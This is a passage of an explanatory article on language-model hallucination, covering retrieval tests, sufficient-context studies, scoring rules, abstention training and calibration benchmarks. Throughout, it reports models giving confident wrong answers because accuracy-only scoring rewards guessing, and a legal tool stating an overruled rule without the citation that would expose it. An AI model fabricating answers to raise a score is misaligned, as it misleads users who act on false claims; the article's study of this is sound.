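All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents, but this doesn't measure how much retrieval helped, because the tools and GPT-4 were different systems. The researchers had also instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it answer more often. Practical Law's hallucination rate was low mostly because it left questions unanswered or gave answers without citations. Nearly half of its remaining responses contained a hallucination.

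Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the statement first, then added citations and left out any case marked as no longer good law. The omission is particularly worrying for anyone who relies on citations to catch errors, because the false statement had no link to the source that would have exposed it.

### Whether the text was enough

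A fairer test of the retrieval explanation separates questions for which the search found enough information from those for which it did not. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a text sufficient if a reader could give a plausible answer to the question from the text alone. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

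People labelled 115 questions and their accompanying texts in this way, without looking at the models' answers. The texts were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52. The table gives the results for five models from 2024.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Declined, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
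| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Claude's results best support the retrieval explanation. It got two of 63 questions wrong when the text was sufficient and 19 of 52 wrong when the text was insufficient. For GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, the main effect of sufficient text was to turn refusals into correct answers, and the rate of wrong answers hardly changed.

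The numbers are small, and the two groups contain different questions, so one group may have been harder. Some answers that count as wrong may also be faithful to the text, because a text can count as sufficient even if it contains a mistake. When Joren and colleagues examined wrong answers to questions with sufficient text, they found some where the source contradicted the answer key. In others, the model had the necessary facts but failed to combine them, for example on questions that required arithmetic. They could not find a clear cause for a substantial number of the errors.

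Insufficient text creates a separate problem because it can make models more likely to answer. Joren and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer every question without retrieved text but only 18.6% with it, while Claude's share fell from 84.1% to 52%. They don't state which questions these figures cover, but the figures with text are consistent with the roughly 102 questions that had insufficient text in FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers can change over time. Claude's 52% cannot be an average over all the questions in any of their three main datasets, because Claude answered more than 48% correctly in each.

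If that reading is right, Gemini got 41.2% of those questions right and about 40% wrong, after previously declining all of them. An incomplete text can still help, because it may supply a missing step or clarify an ambiguous question. But a text on the right subject seems to make a model more likely to answer, whether or not the text contains the answer. This resembles the false sense of familiarity that Lindsey and colleagues found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

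*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Google's Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no text and 66.1% when it had insufficient text. The comparison probably overstates the harm from insufficient text, because the first figure appears to cover all the questions and the second only those for which the search had failed, which may be harder.

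Joren and colleagues report Mistral 7B's results on the same questions with and without retrieved text, which allows a cleaner comparison. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, retrieval reduced wrong answers from 60.4% to 44.2%, a drop of about 27%. On MuSiQue, where each question requires two to four linked facts, wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%, a drop of 7%. Correct answers on MuSiQue still rose by 22 percentage points, but most of that gain was matched by a fall in refusals, from 29.8% to 11.8%. A developer who measured only accuracy would see a large improvement and miss that the model gave wrong answers nearly as often as before.

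The retrieved text was sufficient for fewer than half of the questions in each set, so many of the remaining errors could be retrieval failures. Mistral was also a small model, even by 2024 standards.

### Whether better retrieval would remove the rest

Supporters of the retrieval explanation can reasonably reply that these tests used poor searches. The models in HALLUHARD couldn't open PDFs, and in Joren and colleagues' tests, the software searched once or used a fixed set of texts, whether or not the texts were enough.

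Newer systems search repeatedly. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that divides a question into smaller searches, then checks whether the results are sufficient. If they aren't, it identifies what is missing and searches again. For instance, to compare the lengths of the two most watched television finales, it must first identify the shows as *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers*, then look up each finale's running time.

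This system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly, even when it had to choose among four collections of documents. Google reports gains of up to 34% over standard RAG on tests of factual accuracy. These are Google's figures for its own product, but they suggest that many of RAG's apparent limits come from stopping the search too early.

These figures are weaker evidence about fabrication. In the television example, the simpler system had replied that it could not find the running times. The better search replaced that reply with a correct answer, which is useful but does not remove a fabrication. The published figures do not show whether the remaining 9.9% were mostly refusals or mostly false answers.

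Another option is to check each answer against the documents before the user sees it. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a small, fast program for this and tested it by planting unsupported statements in answers about documents of around 17,500 tokens. A version that could read only the first 8,000 tokens or so caught 6% of the planted text, while one that read the whole document caught 55%. However, that version's scores imply that roughly half of what it flagged was supported. A larger model would probably do better, but would be slower and more expensive.

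The stronger objection to the retrieval explanation is that some questions have no answer in any document. No search engine can find a private birthday that nobody has put online, for example. Magesh and colleagues point out that a legal question may be new or unsettled, so even a perfect search of every case would not find a definite answer. Fan and colleagues consider obscure facts intrinsically difficult because new ones keep appearing. They think errors in detailed, cited claims are easier to fix, since models can search for the source and read it properly.

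A search can still help with questions that rest on a false premise, because failing to find something is evidence. If a database lists every federal judge and Judge Wilgarten is not among them, the tool can reasonably reply that he does not exist. The legal tools did best on these questions, and Lexis and Westlaw often corrected the user and cited the relevant law. Practical Law refused to answer nearly all of them, and the researchers counted a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.

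An empty search of the open web is much weaker evidence, since the search may have missed a document that contains the fact. Searching again makes sense up to a point, but eventually the system has to either answer or say that it has no answer, and more searching doesn't settle which it should do.

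## Training and scoring models to say they do not know

Researchers can change how readily a model declines to answer without changing what it has stored. Doing so affects how often the model states something false, which suggests that fabrication is not only a memory failure.

### One memory, two instructions

Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and o4-mini the 4,326 SimpleQA questions in two versions. One version contained only the question, and the other added an instruction to guess if unsure because only correct answers would earn credit.

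| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, instruction to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, instruction to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The added instruction contained no information about the questions, but GPT-5-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers with it. When both models guessed, they were about equally accurate, so they probably hold a similar number of these facts. The 56-point gap between their error rates without the instruction therefore comes almost entirely from how readily each model answers.

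GPT-5-mini declined questions selectively. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. Assuming it kept those answers when it had to guess, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined. By declining, it lost right answers to about 6% of all the questions and avoided wrong answers to about 56%, or nearly ten wrong answers avoided for each right one lost. Even so, it gave more wrong answers than right ones to the bare questions.

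These figures vary with the set-up. OpenAI reported somewhat different ones in its GPT-5 system card, a published report on the model's tests, and Kalai and colleagues repeat them in the announcement of their 2025 preprint. In those results, the thinking version of GPT-5-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

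Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. A right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p × (1 + L) is greater than L, so the model should answer only if

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining, a model raises its expected score by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the chance must be above 90%.

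With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 60% confidence, it is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline.

An examiner can create the same incentive by giving credit for declining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and an error earns nothing, the model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 points by answering, so it does better to decline. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiments because it is easier to understand.

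"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An invented answer could therefore score higher than "I don't know" on this test too.

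The arithmetic proves that such tests reward guessing, but not that models learned to guess from them. The preprint's announcement acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The effect depends on developers choosing models and training methods by accuracy scores, and developers can use other criteria. OpenAI itself released GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score that subtracts a point for each error.

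### Telling the model what an error costs

Students usually know whether an exam penalizes wrong answers, and they guess accordingly. Kalai and colleagues propose giving models the same information through an "open rubric," which states the scoring rule next to each question. Readers can then see whether a model declines to answer more often when the penalty for wrong answers is larger.

They tried this on the SimpleQA questions with a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and declines to answer if they don't.

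The next table gives the results without a stated rubric. The paper reports accuracy and the score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
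| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models and a third from Claude, which was already declining about a third of the questions. It also withheld some right answers. Gemini lost one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoided, and GPT-5 lost one for every four. All four models got worse on accuracy alone, so a developer using that measure would reject the check. All four improved when errors carried a one-point penalty.

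Stating the penalty helped even without the check. When the prompt described scoring equivalent to a one-point penalty, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the check raised these scores further, to 0.30 and 0.26.

The check also beat the baseline when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty. Because that prompt told the model never to decline, the model instead picked the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points. Under ordinary scoring, the researchers tested only the version that declines. The comparison therefore favors open rubrics partly because they let the method switch between declining and picking the better answer, though Kalai and colleagues consider this flexibility the main advantage of such rubrics.

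Without the check, all four models had average scores below zero when the stated penalty was three or nine points, so they would have done better to decline every question. At a penalty of three, answering was worthwhile only with more than 75% confidence, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The models did decline more often as the penalty rose, but not enough.

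This experiment changed the prompts and scoring of finished models but didn't train any model under a new scoring rule, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen if the leaderboards changed. Kalai and colleagues also accept that users rarely state a confidence threshold. In ordinary use, a model therefore has to infer that a wrong capacity limit for an elevator matters more than a wrong acronym.

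### Confidence from repeated answers

When Kalai and colleagues asked a widely used chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. The check in their case study relies on invented answers varying in this way. If a model picks a date at random each time, two answers will match only about once in 365 pairs. Researchers can therefore estimate a model's confidence from how often its repeated answers agree, without access to the network's internals.

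The method loses right answers when a model recalls a fact unreliably. Suppose a model answers correctly on 60% of attempts and gives a different wrong answer each time it fails. Two attempts will agree on the right answer only 36% of the time. The check avoids nearly all the wrong answers, but it also withholds 24 of every 60 right ones. Many of the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found could be of this kind, where the fact is stored in the weights but the model doesn't recall it every time.

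A mistake that a model makes consistently can pass the check. In the earlier example of the Volvo B58 bus, Gemma gave the wrong answer "BMW" a probability of 76%, so two attempts would both produce it about 58% of the time.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, ran into the same problem with a more elaborate check. Her program compares three answers to the same question, rewords the question to see whether the answer changes, and measures how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text. It averages the three results, each between 0 and 1, and blocks the answer if

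1 − average > 0.55

She compared this gate with a plain instruction to decline when the evidence is insufficient. The test had 50 questions, ten of them answerable from the supplied text. For the other 40, the text lacked the answer or two sources contradicted each other, so the right response was to decline. The table shows the share of all 50 questions on which each model's answer counted as a hallucination.

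| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini decline one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate withheld none. But on the ten questions with contradictory sources, the gate let through seven answers from each model. The models had picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, in words that appeared in the text.

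Hintsanen concludes that neither method is enough alone. Her figures support this only for GPT-3.5-turbo, where the combination avoided one more error than the instruction alone. For the other two models, the instruction did as well without the gate. All three models are old, and one question in ten is a very rough measure of the downside.

In a second test, she gave the models 100 general-knowledge questions with no text. GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62 of them with the instruction and all 100 with the gate. But the test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. Without text, one of the gate's three measures is always zero, so the other two must add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2 for an answer to pass. The gate would probably withhold many facts the model can recall.

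### Asking a model how sure it is

A program can also simply ask the model for a percentage. To test these percentages, researchers usually sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 30 are right, the error is 60 percentage points.

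*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* measured this for 14 models in August 2026, with thinking switched off. The questions covered things a model should have difficulty answering, such as obscure facts and events after its training. On unhedged answers alone, Claude 5 Sonnet had an error of about 14 points and Gemma 4 31B had an error of about 74. More cautious models were not reliably better calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined or hedged more often than any other model but was only average at judging its own answers.

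The confidence scores that models report when they decline to answer are of little use. The prompt instructed models to report zero confidence when they gave no factual answer, but the median model did so after only 36% of its refusals. Some models reported scores such as 95%, perhaps as a measure of confidence that declining was right.

Good confidence calibration would not by itself prevent fabrication. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could invent every answer and still have a calibration error of zero, if it gave each answer a 0% chance of being right. Confidence estimates reduce fabrication only if the model, or the software around it, withholds or qualifies low-confidence answers.

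### Why obscure facts are harder to decline

Fan and colleagues' experiment on fictitious and obscure items used 350 short questions in seven sets of 50. Two sets covered real but little-known items (artworks from local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations), and two covered invented artworks and papers. The other three asked about extremely obscure or fabricated facts in geography, history and science.

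As described earlier, the models declined the invented items more readily, and this did not seem to depend on the subject. Fan and colleagues call the real but obscure items a dangerous middle zone. Suppose a model has seen a paper's title and field, and its best guess about the data the paper used has a 15% chance of being right. That guess is worth making on a test that scores only accuracy, but a guess about an invented paper can never be right. If each error loses a point, the model should decline both questions.

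Partial knowledge also makes confidence harder to judge. In the announcement of their preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that a small model can sometimes recognise its limits more easily than a large one. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence for each. They add that good calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, though it can still take a lot of memory, as in Wang and colleagues' example.

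The 14-model study used 3,000 questions, divided equally among fabricated entities, events after a model's training, obscure facts, and documents from which the researchers had removed the answer. The results for five of the models follow, with "wrong" and "right" including only unhedged answers.

| Model | Declined or hedged | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 3% | 11% |
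| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 10% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 13% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 9% | 63% |

Claude 5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V4 gave the same share of right answers, but DeepSeek gave twice as many wrong ones. The models found nearly all the missing values once the researchers put them back into the documents, so poor reading does not explain such differences. A program sorted the responses by fixed rules, and a check against human coders suggested that it somewhat exaggerated the differences between models.

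Obscure facts had the lowest average score of the four kinds, 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for the incomplete documents. Part of this gap comes from the study's combined score, which gives 0.75 points for declining and only 0.45 for a right answer without a hedge, excluding a separate calibration component. The models answered 24% of the obscure questions correctly, so giving right answers the same credit as declining would raise the average only to about 0.47.

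The models' scores on fabricated entities ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, so they differ widely in how often they decline questions about things that don't exist. Accuracy scoring may help explain this, because a false answer about something fictitious and a refusal both score zero, so developers have no reason to prefer either.

Declining to answer also seems to involve more than one skill. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on fabricated entities but eleventh on documents with the answer removed, while Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on fabricated entities and first on the documents. A model that notices that a name is unfamiliar may still make up a figure that a document leaves out.

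### How current models compare

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions across 42 subjects, including law, health and software engineering. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it deducts one point for an error and nothing for declining to answer.

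They also report a hallucination rate with an unusual definition:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

This measure leaves out the questions a model gets right. It estimates how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to produce the right answer. Studying fabrication requires separating what a model remembers from whether it answers, and this measure comes close to doing that.

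In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures in this table are calculated from these.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
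| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% | 11% |

Fable answered more questions correctly, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. It would score higher than Carbon if the penalty for an error were less than about half a point, but Artificial Analysis deducts a full point, so Carbon scores higher. We can't tell from the scores how many right answers Carbon withheld, because Fable's 9-point lead in accuracy could also come from having stored more facts.

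Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It is not among the top three on net score, however, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%. In the earlier version of the ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model can achieve such a rate by declining to answer almost every question it would get wrong, however little information it has stored.

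When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The 2026 scores are much higher, even though the new version dropped questions that had become too easy. Better recall and greater caution could both have contributed to the increase. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's early lead to low hallucination rates and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy.

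### Training models to decline

Instead of stating the penalty in every prompt, a developer can apply it during training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer has to decide, as an examiner does, whether the scoring penalizes errors. If the program gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, the threshold t is zero and the model should learn to guess. If it also deducts three points for an error, the model should learn to decline whenever its chance of being right is below 75%.

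Fan and colleagues cite a warning from Song and colleagues (2025) that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. One would expect this from rewards that count only right answers.

Training on written examples carries a different risk. If a developer pairs a question with "I don't know" when the model's weights hold the answer, the model learns to withhold what it knows. If the developer instead supplies a correct answer that the weights do not hold, the model learns to state things it has no basis for. Lin and colleagues (2024), also cited by Fan and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on human-labelled data can make a model less factual when the data contain knowledge new to it. Developers therefore need to match the examples to what the particular model can recall, which they can estimate by asking it each question several times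 beforehand.

Training of this kind appears to work reasonably well. The literature review in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* says Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters sometimes beat untuned ones with 70 billion on tests of declining to answer. The larger models can store far more facts, so the smaller ones presumably did better because of their training. The review also says Yang and colleagues showed that training can make a model's refusals more accurate and its answers more helpful at the same time.

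That second finding matters because a model can decline more often in two ways. It can become less likely to answer any question, which loses right answers along with wrong ones. This is roughly what happened when Nguyen and colleagues amplified the components they labelled abstention-promoting. Or it can get better at identifying the questions it can answer correctly, and so avoid more errors without withholding more right answers. If the storage arguments apply to real networks, limited memory restricts how much a model can improve in the second way.

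Researchers disagree about whether thinking makes models more likely to say they do not know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding reasoning makes models less likely to decline. In the 350-question test, Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 declined significantly more with thinking than without it, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite. They suggest that effective thinking helps a model recognize the limits of its knowledge. Differences in training could equally explain the result, since rewarding only right answers would teach a model to use its thinking to produce a guess. The test contained only obscure and fabricated items, so it does not measure whether thinking also made GPT-5.2 decline more questions that it could easily have answered.

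### Whether declining only hides ignorance

Saying "I don't know" does not give a model the facts it lacks, so a user who asks for Anna's birthday still doesn't learn the date.

A false date can leave the user worse off than no date, because she may act on it. Saying "I don't know" can also lead to the right answer, because software can respond by searching her notes or the web. A confident false answer would not prompt that search. Kalai and colleagues argue that improving accuracy alone will never eliminate hallucination, because some questions will remain unanswerable however good the search becomes.

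The complaint that refusals also hide facts a model has stored is harder to answer. A model that declines as soon as its first attempt seems doubtful would fail to give many facts that it could have recalled by thinking. It would do better to think or search first and decline only if it is still unsure, though this takes more time and computation. The double-answer check also takes more computation, since it needs three calls to the model for each question instead of one.

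A model can also give a doubtful answer and label it as a guess. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring answers only as right, wrong or declined misses this option. If GPT-5-mini had given labelled guesses instead of declining, it would have answered about another 6% of the questions correctly, but it would also have added roughly ten times as many wrong answers. Some users disregard warnings about low confidence, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding doubtful answers may be better for them.
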